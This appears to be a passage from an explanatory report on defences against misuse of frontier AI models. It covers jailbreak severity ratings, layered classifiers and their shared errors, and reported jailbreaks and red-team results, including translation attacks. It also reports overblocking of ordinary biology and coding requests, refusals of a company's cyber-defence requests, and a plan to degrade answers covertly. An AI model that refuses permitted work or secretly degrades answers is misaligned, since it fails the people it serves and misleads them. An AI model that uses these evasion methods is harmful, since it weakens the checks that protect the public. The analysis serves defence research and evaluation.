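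Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregard how many resources an attack needs. They give their attackers large amounts of computing power to find out whether a defence can fail at all, which is the usual standard in computer security. They add that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware should not count as secure in the way that encryption is. Both sides can accept the test results but differ over how persistent real attackers are, which depends on whether the attacker is a curious teenager or a state intelligence service. The reply justifies spending money on filters, but not releasing a model whose misuse would be catastrophic if even one determined group got past them.

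### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

If some jailbreaks are inevitable, developers need a way to decide which are urgent. They had no agreed method in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a very similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

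Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* explains the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The last column of the table rates an invented case in which a jailbreak gets a model to write a working attack on one brand of office router. The model performs as well as it could with no defences. The jailbreak cannot be adapted to any other target, and an expert has to guide the model throughout, but the instructions for the jailbreak are on a public forum.

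| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Router case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without defences | 3 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

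The case scores 3 out of 6 for both severity and likelihood. The framework adds the two scores and converts the total into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain affects the rating most, because it limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. If a free tool could attack the same router next year, the capability gain would fall to 0 and the jailbreak would drop to the bottom of the scale, even if a novice could use it by then.

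Anthropic illustrates this moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have received a high rating. Today the same output would provide no capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. Under Anthropic's draft, staff can also raise the calculated rating, for instance when a fix will take a long time, but they cannot lower it.

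Comparing against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but those tools include other companies' poorly defended models. If one company's model gives anyone the same help for a few hundred dollars, a jailbreak of a better-defended model scores low on capability gain. Weak defences at one company can therefore make failures at another look less serious. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

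### Government testers and safety cases

Government testers can examine defences that outsiders cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models' dangerous capabilities and their defences against misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for testing these defences. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the defences of Claude Fable 5 before and after Anthropic strengthened them in June 2026. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their defences so that the testers can attack both before release.

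Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both versions of the defences extraordinarily strong. This is useful evidence because the researchers have no product to sell, but the public learned of it from the company they had tested. Anthropic's announcement omits the number of attacks, the hours spent and the false positive rate, so readers cannot compare the result with FAR.AI's.

Developers also can't tell from test results alone whether a defence is good enough for release. To make that judgement, they can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For example, an argument that a developer's service will rarely contribute to a chemical attack might need four claims.

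| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Few attackers find a universal jailbreak before a ban | Red-teaming, tests of account monitoring |
| The developer quickly blocks jailbreaks that become public | Drills, records of past repairs |
| Partial answers are not enough to complete the project | Supervised trials with non-experts |
| Every route to the model has the same defences | An audit of apps and developer interfaces |

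Numbers show how the steps depend on each other. If 200 people a year seriously try, the defences let 1% of them through, and 5% of those could then carry out an attack, the developer should expect

200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1

attacks a year, or one in ten years. If the defences really let 5% through, the figure rises to one every two years. Red-teaming can improve the estimate of the second number, but the first depends on intelligence about attackers and the third on difficult experiments or expert judgement. Someone also has to decide whether one attack in ten years is acceptable.

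Writing the argument out lets critics see these assumptions and attack the weakest one. The assumptions may still be false, and a developer that writes its own safety case has a reason to choose favourable numbers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these defences are effective, compare them across models or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

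### The harm a defence prevents

A defence is meant to prevent harm in real use, but the attack success rate measured in a test can be a very poor guide to how much harm it prevents.

Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with the same kind of attack, and its defences stop 95 of them. If 70 of the 95 get equivalent help from another model, the defences have kept that help from 25 people. If only one of those 25 had the money, materials and patience to carry out the attack, the defences have prevented one attack. The attack success rate is 5% regardless of how many of these people would have caused harm.

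FAR.AI's results differed between models, so it is a realistic concern that a blocked attacker will switch to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attackers who, when one model refuses, try others until they give up, get caught or find one that helps. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers and a terrorist group used AI models, so there is some demand for such help. These cases provide no information about people whom a refusal discouraged, because people who abandon a plan rarely report it. To estimate how much harm a defence prevents, researchers would need to know what blocked users did next, but a provider's logs don't show what users do after they leave.

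## How layers work together in deployed models

Any single defence can fail, so developers of the most capable models run several at once, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. An attack that gets past the model's trained refusals may still trigger a classifier, and a user who gets past both may still lose their account. An extra layer adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the others.

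### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and any one of them can stop an attack. If their errors are independent, the probability that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Let c be the share of attacks that defeat every layer, and suppose the layers' errors on the other attacks are independent. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so its miss rate on the other attacks is q = (0.1 − c)/(1 − c). The combined miss rate is

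M = c + (1 − c) · q³

| Attacks that defeat every layer (c) | Combined miss rate (M) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% |

With an overlap of only 1%, more than ten times as many attacks get through as would if the layers failed independently. Attackers also repeat what works, so c tends to grow once somebody finds and shares such an attack.

Layers are likely to share errors when they use the same information or were trained on the same examples. For example, every layer that judges only a request's wording will miss bad intent that the wording hides, but account review may still catch the user. Errors can also offset each other, because an elaborate disguise that confuses the model may be what a classifier trained on jailbreaks detects.

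Extra layers also add false alarms. If each of the three layers wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag about 0.3% when their errors are independent and 0.1% when they all flag the same requests. Layers that make different mistakes therefore catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

The protection from a cascade's stages does not add up in this way, because an attack gets through if any stage misses it. Deployed systems often use a cascade as one layer among several.

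### OpenAI's layers

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, released in July 2026. OpenAI's system card describes four layers that protect it against biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse.

1. Training teaches the model to refuse prohibited requests.
2. On Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, activation classifiers work like probes while the model writes. If they find a suspicious pattern, the service pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. The service then either resumes the answer or blocks it.
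3. A cascade scans every conversation. Fast classifiers determine whether the text concerns a guarded topic. If any of them flags it, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard sorts the answer by type of threat and blocks the high-risk types.
4. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold and may restrict or ban them.

In the second layer, the system pauses a suspicious answer so that the user can't read any harmful part before a careful check finishes. It doesn't pause other answers, so most users never wait.

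The cascade caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a set of deliberately difficult examples. OpenAI drew the examples from borderline real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic conversations, so these figures do not measure the cascade's performance on ordinary traffic.

### Do the layers fail together?

OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, or make their errors less alike. The system card does not report whether this works, but it gives separate recall figures for the checks on requests and on answers, which allow a rough estimate of how much those two checks overlap.

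| | Missed in the request | Missed in the answer | Missed in both, if independent | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

The overall recall is higher than the recall of either check alone, so a case appears to count as caught if either check flags it. If so, the two checks together miss about four times as many cases as they would if their misses were independent. In cybersecurity, checking the request alone catches 74.9% of cases, but adding it to the answer check raises recall by only 0.8 percentage points.

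A large overlap between the two checks is unsurprising because they belong to the same monitoring system. Trained refusals and the monitors may overlap less. OpenAI tested both against a universal jailbreak, found by automated search, on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym. With blocking turned off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The trained refusals evidently did little to stop the model on these tasks, so nearly all the protection had to come from the monitors. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the defences. The 0% figure shows that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but it is not an estimate of how well the defences would stop a new attack.

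In every round of testing before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity that got past all of the system's real-time layers, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's capabilities intact. The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including access to the monitor's chain of thought, the exact wording of its policy and immediate feedback on its decisions. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

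Evidence on other pairs of layers is mixed. Probes and text classifiers seem to make partly different mistakes, both in Anthropic's tests and when an attacker targets the probe. But the best activation-based detector that Mishra and colleagues tested mostly predicted whether the model itself would refuse, so a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusal would probably get past the detector too.

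Gemini also uses probes. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for Gemini that combines a probe with a language model, and it did better than either alone, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes. But the published error rates come from research designs for cyberattack requests only, so they do not measure Gemini's defences as a whole.

These results support combining layers that use different information, but they do not justify multiplying the layers' miss rates as if the errors were independent.

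### How much of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from training

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, keeps the same monitors against misuse and adds one to detect unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts.

| Jailbreak test | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
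| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI ran these tests with its production safeguards off, so the gains came from training rather than deployment defences. The comparison also puts Sol at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had instructed the models that wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise these attacks.

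Sol's results also show why calculations about layers must use miss rates from tests under attack. Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in OpenAI's general refusal test, but refused 10.3% in the jailbreak test. A layer that misses about 6% of cases in one test can therefore miss about 90% when the prompts are designed to defeat it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. Some of Astra's answers to the remaining 17.1% of requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse may have carried little risk, since SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that such answers vary widely.

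Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and the company added defences against them. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

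Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners with some safeguards removed. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, meaning attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

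If a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the service told the user. Anthropic reported that this handoff, called fallback, happened in less than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. If a jailbreak lowers a classifier's score for a harmful request from 0.9 to 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 would let the request through, but a threshold of 0.1 would still stop it. The lower threshold also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.1 and 0.5. A weak jailbreak might lower a score from 0.15 to 0.05 and get past the classifier, but a request that started at 0.15 was probably harmless.

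Tests before launch suggested the defences were strong. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

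Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average, but rates varied widely between users because nearly all biology questions triggered one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terminology set off the filters, and developers and security specialists also reported many false positives.

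Anthropic argued that this approach let it release Fable 5 sooner. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while refining the biology classifier. The earlier release was clearly a good trade for programmers, but biologists gained little from it because they could not use the model for biology.

### Answering, falling back or refusing

Fallback makes a wide safety margin easier to justify, because an honest user loses some quality instead of the whole answer. The right choice depends on the probability p that the person asking is malicious. Suppose an honest user gains 1 from the strong model's answer and 0.8 from the weaker model's, while a malicious user causes expected harm of 1,000 with the strong model and 100 with the weaker one. These values are invented. The expected value of each choice is

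answer = (1 − p) · 1 − p · 1,000

fallback = (1 − p) · 0.8 − p · 100

refusal = 0

Answering is best when p is below about 0.02%, fallback between 0.02% and 0.8%, and refusal above that. Without fallback, refusal would become worthwhile at about 0.1%. Fallback therefore lets a service act on weaker suspicion, and lets it help people when p is between 0.1% and 0.8% instead of refusing them.

Falling back to a weaker model is worthwhile only if that model is much less dangerous. If both models could cause the same harm, fallback would give honest users a worse answer without protecting anyone, so a deployer has to test the weaker model on the same harmful tasks. The deployer also has to be able to change the fallback model as models improve. By August, Fable 5's biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

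When GPT-5.6's safeguards block a prompt in ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the user can choose to retry it on a less capable model.

### Hidden degradation of answers

Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers, without telling the user, to prompts that appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, which listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. Only the first two are deployment defences. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

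Using Claude to develop competing models already violated Anthropic's terms, and the company argued that a technical safeguard would keep the model from helping the people most willing to break them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile". According to Understanding AI, critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably or use it for public-interest research. Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and changed the plan so that these requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and users would be told.

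Hidden defences have one advantage over visible ones. Attackers who receive a plausible but poor answer may never realise that a defence was triggered, whereas those who see a block know they have been detected and can rephrase the request until it gets through.

The same secrecy harms honest users more than a block would. At a rate of 0.03%, 300 in every million requests would be affected, and some of those would be false alarms. A researcher whose request was blocked could use another model, but one who received a degraded answer might build on it without knowing it was degraded. People outside the company also couldn't count such errors, which they can do when safeguards act visibly. In the benchmark results for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported which tests its safeguards had affected and whether a blocked task had scored zero or gone to a weaker model.

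Hidden action is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and false alarms are very rare. Anthropic used it for a commercial and strategic concern, but not for biology or cybersecurity, where the potential harm was greatest.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

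Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and to none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

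According to Anthropic, the report triggered the controls, but its account does not include the government's reasoning. The government may have worried that Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, so only the safeguards kept the public from its full abilities, and someone had shown a way past them three days after the launch. Tests showing that other models could do the same tasks establish that those particular answers added little danger, but they do not rule out that the technique, with more work, could unlock something worse.

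Anthropic's own rules also partly support the government. Anthropic's later list of what the classifiers should block treats finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk and something to block. The exploit demonstration, however simple, was arguably high-risk by that standard. Cybersecurity experts, however, urged the government to lift the restrictions, according to a June 15 headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

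The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the classifier caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The company did not publish how many more.

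The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and is weak evidence about variations that an attacker might develop after the change. Blocking may also have prevented less than the figure suggests, because requests flagged by the new classifier went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own defences blocked the request, a user could get much the same help from that model. By Anthropic's reasoning, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers to prevent something barely dangerous. Its main benefit may have been to show the government that the company could close a reported gap.

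### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic then spent months reducing the false alarms. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on August 7 that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85%. The company had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now help with most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so professional biologists remained largely excluded.

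*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. One observer joked that even the new version would not explain how babies are made.

A fall of 85% could come from a more accurate classifier, from a higher threshold, which usually means more misses, or from both. Anthropic says that its new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones, and that the company also moved the boundary to allow more. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

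The cybersecurity margin narrowed in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this drop came from a rule change that let users find vulnerabilities with the new, more capable model, but not write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

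Fable 5.1's system card says that Anthropic kept a wide margin because the model was better at cybersecurity, and that the model's safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that unnecessary blocks fell by about another 55% in early testing. If that applied equally to cybersecurity in Claude Code, interventions there would fall to about 18% of their earlier level (0.40 × 0.45). Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests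 to Opus 5.

Anthropic also loosened its data retention requirement, a layer of defence that most users never encounter. At the June launch, it required all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1, it began to let eligible businesses use the model without any retention while it prepared a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until a business using the model without retention adopts this system, Anthropic is less likely to link that business's suspicious requests.

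### Speed of repair

The three main repairs to Fable 5 took different amounts of time. Anthropic reversed the hidden degradation in a day, because that required only a policy change and an existing fallback. Blocking the Amazon technique and getting the controls lifted took 18 days. The large cut in biology fallbacks came more than eight weeks after the launch.

This order is likely to be common. A developer can block a reported jailbreak by training a classifier on examples of it, then check the result by running the same attack again. Reducing false alarms requires examples of many kinds of harmless request, and the developer has to test each change to make sure it has not reopened an old gap. OpenAI, for instance, reran known jailbreaks against Astra before release and found no material loss of protection.

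Quick repairs also tend to be broad. On the first day, the developer may have only one report and little idea which variations of the jailbreak will work, so the safest rule covers everything similar. A broad rule is reasonable when the jailbreak could enable severe harm. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. For a minor jailbreak, taking a few days to write a narrower rule may do less harm than weeks of false alarms for people debugging their own code.

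## Where deployment defences do not reach

Anthropic could close the gap that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 because every request to that model passes through systems the company controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company has that control. Even when a provider has it, a blocked attacker can try a competitor's model, and some harms arise from exchanges that contain nothing a filter should block. A more accurate classifier would not solve any of these problems.

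### When anyone can run the model

The developer of an open-weight model can protect its own hosted version with classifiers, probes and account reviews, but anyone who downloads the weights decides which safeguards, if any, to use with their copy. A fraudster would leave out a filter that a hospital might add to protect patients.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban users, repair its safeguards for everyone or withdraw it. Refusal training remains in the weights, but people who have them can often reverse it.

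Some recent open-weight models refuse little to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. TechInformed reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in government tests. A model should not refuse every dual-use task, but if it also attempts offensive tasks, the only protection is what its operator adds.

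Size limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3 is too big to run locally in practice, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can run the same classifiers as the provider of a closed model (one whose weights are private). An attacker can avoid hosting companies by renting computers to run the model or by choosing a smaller one.

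### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

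Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The US testing centre CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public scores may make open-weight models look closer than they are.

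A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. One set of 41 tests used flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 never got as far as running code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tests. The comparison models had their system-level safeguards switched off, so the results compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them.

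AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a dangerous new ability, their defences restrict who can use it, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Once an open-weight model catches up, anyone can use a similar ability without those defences. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months for models released up to June 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It cautions that later open-weight models may not match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

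### What developers and hosts can still do

A developer has the most control before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then released the weights. Two weeks may be enough to fix some of the flaws the partners find, but many organisations take longer to install fixes.

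After a model is released, sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove versions modified for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a safer version, but users do not have to install it.

Removing a filter does not give a model knowledge it never learned, so developers turn to training-time measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above Kimi K3's score of 33.3%.

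Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Unlearning is much easier to undo than filtering. In their 2025 update, they cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

A developer can also estimate the worst case by fine-tuning its own model for harm before release. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test is useful only if the developer tries as hard as a real attacker would, and attackers have years after release to improve their methods.

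### The case for open weights

Much of the public evidence about defences exists because researchers could download models. The studies of probes by Wu and Wei and by Duan, for example, used open-weight models, whose activations anyone can read. Guard models such as Llama Guard are open-weight too, so a small business can filter conversations without sending them to another company.

Open weights also help organisations when closed models refuse their requests. When attackers targeted Hugging Face in 2026, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help. @IT reports that Hugging Face used GLM for its defence instead. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) argues from such events that closed models are not inherently safer. Programmes for vetted users could prevent some of these refusals, but a company under attack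 cannot wait for approval.

Some of these benefits do not require the most capable models to be open. Researchers can study probes on models with a few billion weights, and a guard model does not need the ability to attack a computer network. The Hugging Face case is harder to answer, because a defender may need a model as capable as the attacker's. Moonshot similarly argues in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

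Developers can decide whether to publish a model's weights by estimating the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Moonshot applies a version of this test when it says it aims not to release weights that extend the frontier of cyber capability. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, ten releases would raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

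### When a defence moves misuse elsewhere

If one provider blocks attackers, some will move to a provider that does not. This is called displacement, and it reduces the benefit of a defence without necessarily eliminating it.

Suppose 100 people ask provider A for help with an attack. A then installs a filter that stops 90 of them. Of those 90, a share *m* get help from provider B, which has no filter, and the rest give up. If h(A) and h(B) are the average harm from each person that A or B helps, the filter reduces total harm by

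90 × [h(A) − m × h(B)]

The filter therefore helps whenever m × h(B) is less than h(A). The table applies this to four invented cases.

| Case | h(A) | h(B) | Blocked people who get help from B | Total harm without the filter | Total harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's model is less capable | 10 | 6 | 60 | 1,000 | 460 |
| B's model is equally capable | 10 | 10 | 60 | 1,000 | 700 |
| B's model is equally capable and nobody gives up | 10 | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
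| A's account reviews would have halved the harm, and B has none | 5 | 10 | 60 | 500 | 650 |

When B's model is less capable, the filter cuts successful misuse at A by 90% but total harm by only 54%. It does not reduce total harm if B's model is equally capable and every blocked person moves there. It increases total harm when A would have caught many of the attackers later and B keeps no records, which could happen if people move to an open-weight model on their own computers. A can reduce this risk by investigating the people it blocks.

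The lag between closed and open-weight models affects which case applies. While A's model is months ahead, attackers who switch to an open-weight model get worse help. Once an open-weight model catches up, a filter on A's model protects only against people who give up or can't run the alternative. The filter's value then depends mostly on *m*, which providers cannot determine from their logs.

Ordinary customers switch models easily. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT. These customers were mostly lawful, and price may explain much of the change, so the figures do not measure how many attackers switch, but they suggest that the effort of switching would stop few people. The differences FAR.AI found between leading models also give attackers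 a reason to switch.

If the weakest provider improved its defences, people blocked by one hosted service would be less likely to switch to another, but they could still switch to models they run themselves. Safeguards outside AI systems can cover both hosted and self-run models. Bengio and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order and check whether the requests contain dangerous sequences. This check works the same way whichever model the customer used, or if they used none.

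### What developers have to disclose

Judging whether these defences work requires data from real use, and little is available. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there were still important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because developers change models too quickly for anyone to study them under realistic conditions. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers unevenly publish model cards and system cards, the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limitations. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

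Some disclosure is now a legal duty in the EU. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues note that signatories commit to tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

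Under the Code, a provider also gives the AI Office a report on each such model's risks and the measures taken against them. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but lets them withhold trade secrets and details that would weaken security.

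Neither the Code nor the California law requires developers to publish a standard set of error rates. A company can therefore describe a classifier at length without revealing how many harmful requests it misses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their defences secret. An attacker who knew a classifier's exact rules and threshold could test disguised requests on a copy before trying them on the real service. That reason is much weaker for the share of ordinary requests blocked, the number of accounts banned or the share of bans reversed on appeal. Publishing those figures would give attackers little help, and it would let outsiders see how often the defences wrongly block or ban honest users.

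### Languages, images and sound

A defence can have a low average error rate and still work badly for some users. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests in most languages but 50% in a language that accounts for 2% of them. Its overall miss rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50%, or 5.9%, which is only slightly above the rate for most languages, but an attacker can write every request in the weaker language and get about half of them past the classifier.

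A model trained to refuse harmful requests in one language may still comply with them in another. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of the requests in at least one of the languages they tried, compared with about 1% in English. The experiment used an old model and did not test today's classifiers, so the figure is a poor estimate of current performance.

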